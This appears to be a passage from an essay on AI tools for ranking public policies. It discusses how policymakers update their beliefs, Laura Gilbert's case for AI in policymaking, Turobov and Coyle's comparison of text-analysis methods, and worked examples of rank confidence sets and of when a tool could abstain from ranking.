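Sceptical readers limit the harm an overconfident summary does, but policymakers may not be sceptical enough. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers the results of evaluations and asked what they now believed. The policymakers gave good news more weight than bad news and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. If officials generally react this way, printing an interval beside each effect will not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

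Evidence may also have little influence on whether governments adopt a policy. US city departments adopted 27% of the 73 nudges they tested. In an early draft, DellaVigna and colleagues report that the share was 25% for nudges that seemed to make things worse and 30% for those with a significant benefit. Staff recalled the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they mentioned them, so they had not forgotten them. Habit mattered far more than the results. Departments adopted 14 of 21 nudges that changed a letter or email they already sent, but only 6 of 52 that required a new one.

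When departments adopted a nudge after testing several versions, they chose the most effective version in five of six cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that a ranking may influence how officials carry out a policy more than whether they adopt it.

### Speed and judgement

Laura Gilbert, who worked in Downing Street's data science team and now leads AI work at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks governments should use the new tools. In a talk reported in *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026), she said that policy experts had dismissed her models, and that expert decisions often rest on confidence rather than accuracy. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) compares good policymaking with what she saw more than once in practice, when four men settled a policy overnight, over pizza, for announcement in the morning.

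Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, launched in 2014 without a pilot. The government paid private companies partly according to whether offenders reoffended, but the data took two years to arrive and could not be attributed to any one company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, while the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. She says such failures almost always happen because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

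A tool that takes minutes and makes some mistakes could be a large improvement over an overnight meeting. But better access to evidence might not have stopped the reform, since the ministry went ahead despite objections from probation staff. The useful questions were also about delivery and measurement, and a tool could identify them without ranking policies.

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of Cambridge University, argue that people have to choose how a model analyses the evidence. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes their test of four ways to find the themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI: five human experts, a statistical model that groups words, a customised GPT-4 guided by an analyst, and a script that automatically sent every document to GPT-4. The experts noticed assumptions that the AI models missed. The guided model offered the best balance of depth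 and coverage.

The script looked the most objective, but it produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine using criteria they wrote themselves. Whoever writes such criteria shapes the final list of themes. Turobov and Coyle conclude that no technical test can determine which method to use, and that an accountable official should approve the method. The models were from 2024, but better ones would not remove the need to choose a method.

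Merging similar programmes can change how a tool ranks them. Suppose individual tutoring raises scores by 0.20 SD, online tutoring by 0.04 and a breakfast programme by 0.10. If the tool merges the two kinds of tutoring, they average 0.12 and "tutoring" ranks first. A district that then buys the cheaper online version would have raised scores more with breakfast. The finished list doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of tutoring, so an official has to notice it before they are averaged.

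Gilbert's argument and this one are compatible if the software searches and extracts while people decide what belongs together. That still takes time, which the people in the overnight meeting did not have.

### Showing the doubt in a ranking

If officials overlook intervals, a tool can build the uncertainty into the ranking. Suppose a district is comparing four programmes. Each programme's average effect has a standard error of 0.02 SD, and true effects vary between districts with a standard deviation of 0.10.

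Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a way to calculate a confidence set for each option's rank, meaning the range of ranks that the data can't rule out. In a simple version, a tool would:

1. Calculate an interval for the difference between every pair of options, wide enough that all the intervals are right together 95% of the time.
2. Call one option clearly better than another if their interval excludes zero.
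3. Set each option's best possible rank at one plus the number of options clearly better than it.
4. Set its worst possible rank at the total number of options minus the number clearly worse than it.

Four options make six pairs, and the interval for each pair extends about 0.073 SD either side of the estimated difference. Tutoring, for example, is clearly better than summer classes because the difference between them is 0.08 SD, which is more than 0.073.

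| Option | Average effect (SD) | Possible ranks, on average | Chance of being best in this district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 0.15 | 1–2 | 49% |
| Breakfast | 0.10 | 1–3 | 27% |
| Summer classes | 0.07 | 2–4 | 18% |
| Laptops | 0.00 | 3–4 | 6% |

The possible ranks show that tutoring or breakfast may have the highest average effect and that the other two options do not, whereas a plain list would only have ordered the four options. Sorting them into tiers would lose some of this information, because the evidence can't distinguish breakfast from either tutoring or summer classes, even though tutoring clearly beats summer classes. It would be safer to list, beside each option, the others that the evidence can't distinguish from it.

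These ranks apply to average effects. Under the two-level model, effects in the district may differ from the average, and allowing for this widens each interval to about 0.37 SD either side. Every option could then rank anywhere from first to fourth. The last column is more informative here, because it shows how often each option comes first across many random draws of the effects, assuming normal errors and independent local effects. A tool that left out local variation would give tutoring a 96% chance of being best, but its chance in this district is only 49%.

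The chance of being best can mislead too, because it favours uncertain options. Suppose two programmes each have a forecast effect of 0.10 SD with an error of 0.05, and a third has a forecast effect of 0.08 SD with an error of 0.30. The third has about a 44% chance of being best, against 28% for each of the others, even though it has the lowest expected effect and a substantial chance of doing harm. A tool should therefore also report the expected effect and the chance of harm.

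Sometimes a tool should decline to rank the options and explain why, for example because no study covers a programme run by a school district, or because the options differ by less than the likely error. The district still has to choose, and tutoring remains its best choice on these figures. But if it knows how uncertain the ranking is, it could give more weight to cost or run a pilot. Learning every programme's local effect before choosing would raise its expected gain from 0.15 to about 0.20 SD, so a pilot could be worth at most 0.05 SD to the district, before counting the pilot's cost.

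How sure a tool should be before it ranks policies depends on how serious a mistake would be. A district can stop serving breakfast after a year, but Kenya's government ended up giving 18,000 contract teachers permanent jobs, which is harder to reverse. Developers also have to report how often a tool abstains, because one that ranked only the easiest pairs would look very accurate but be of little use. They could start with AI forecasts like those in Vivalt's test. The intervals on those forecasts were mostly well calibrated for trial results, but developers would have to widen them for a programme that a new implementer runs at full scale.
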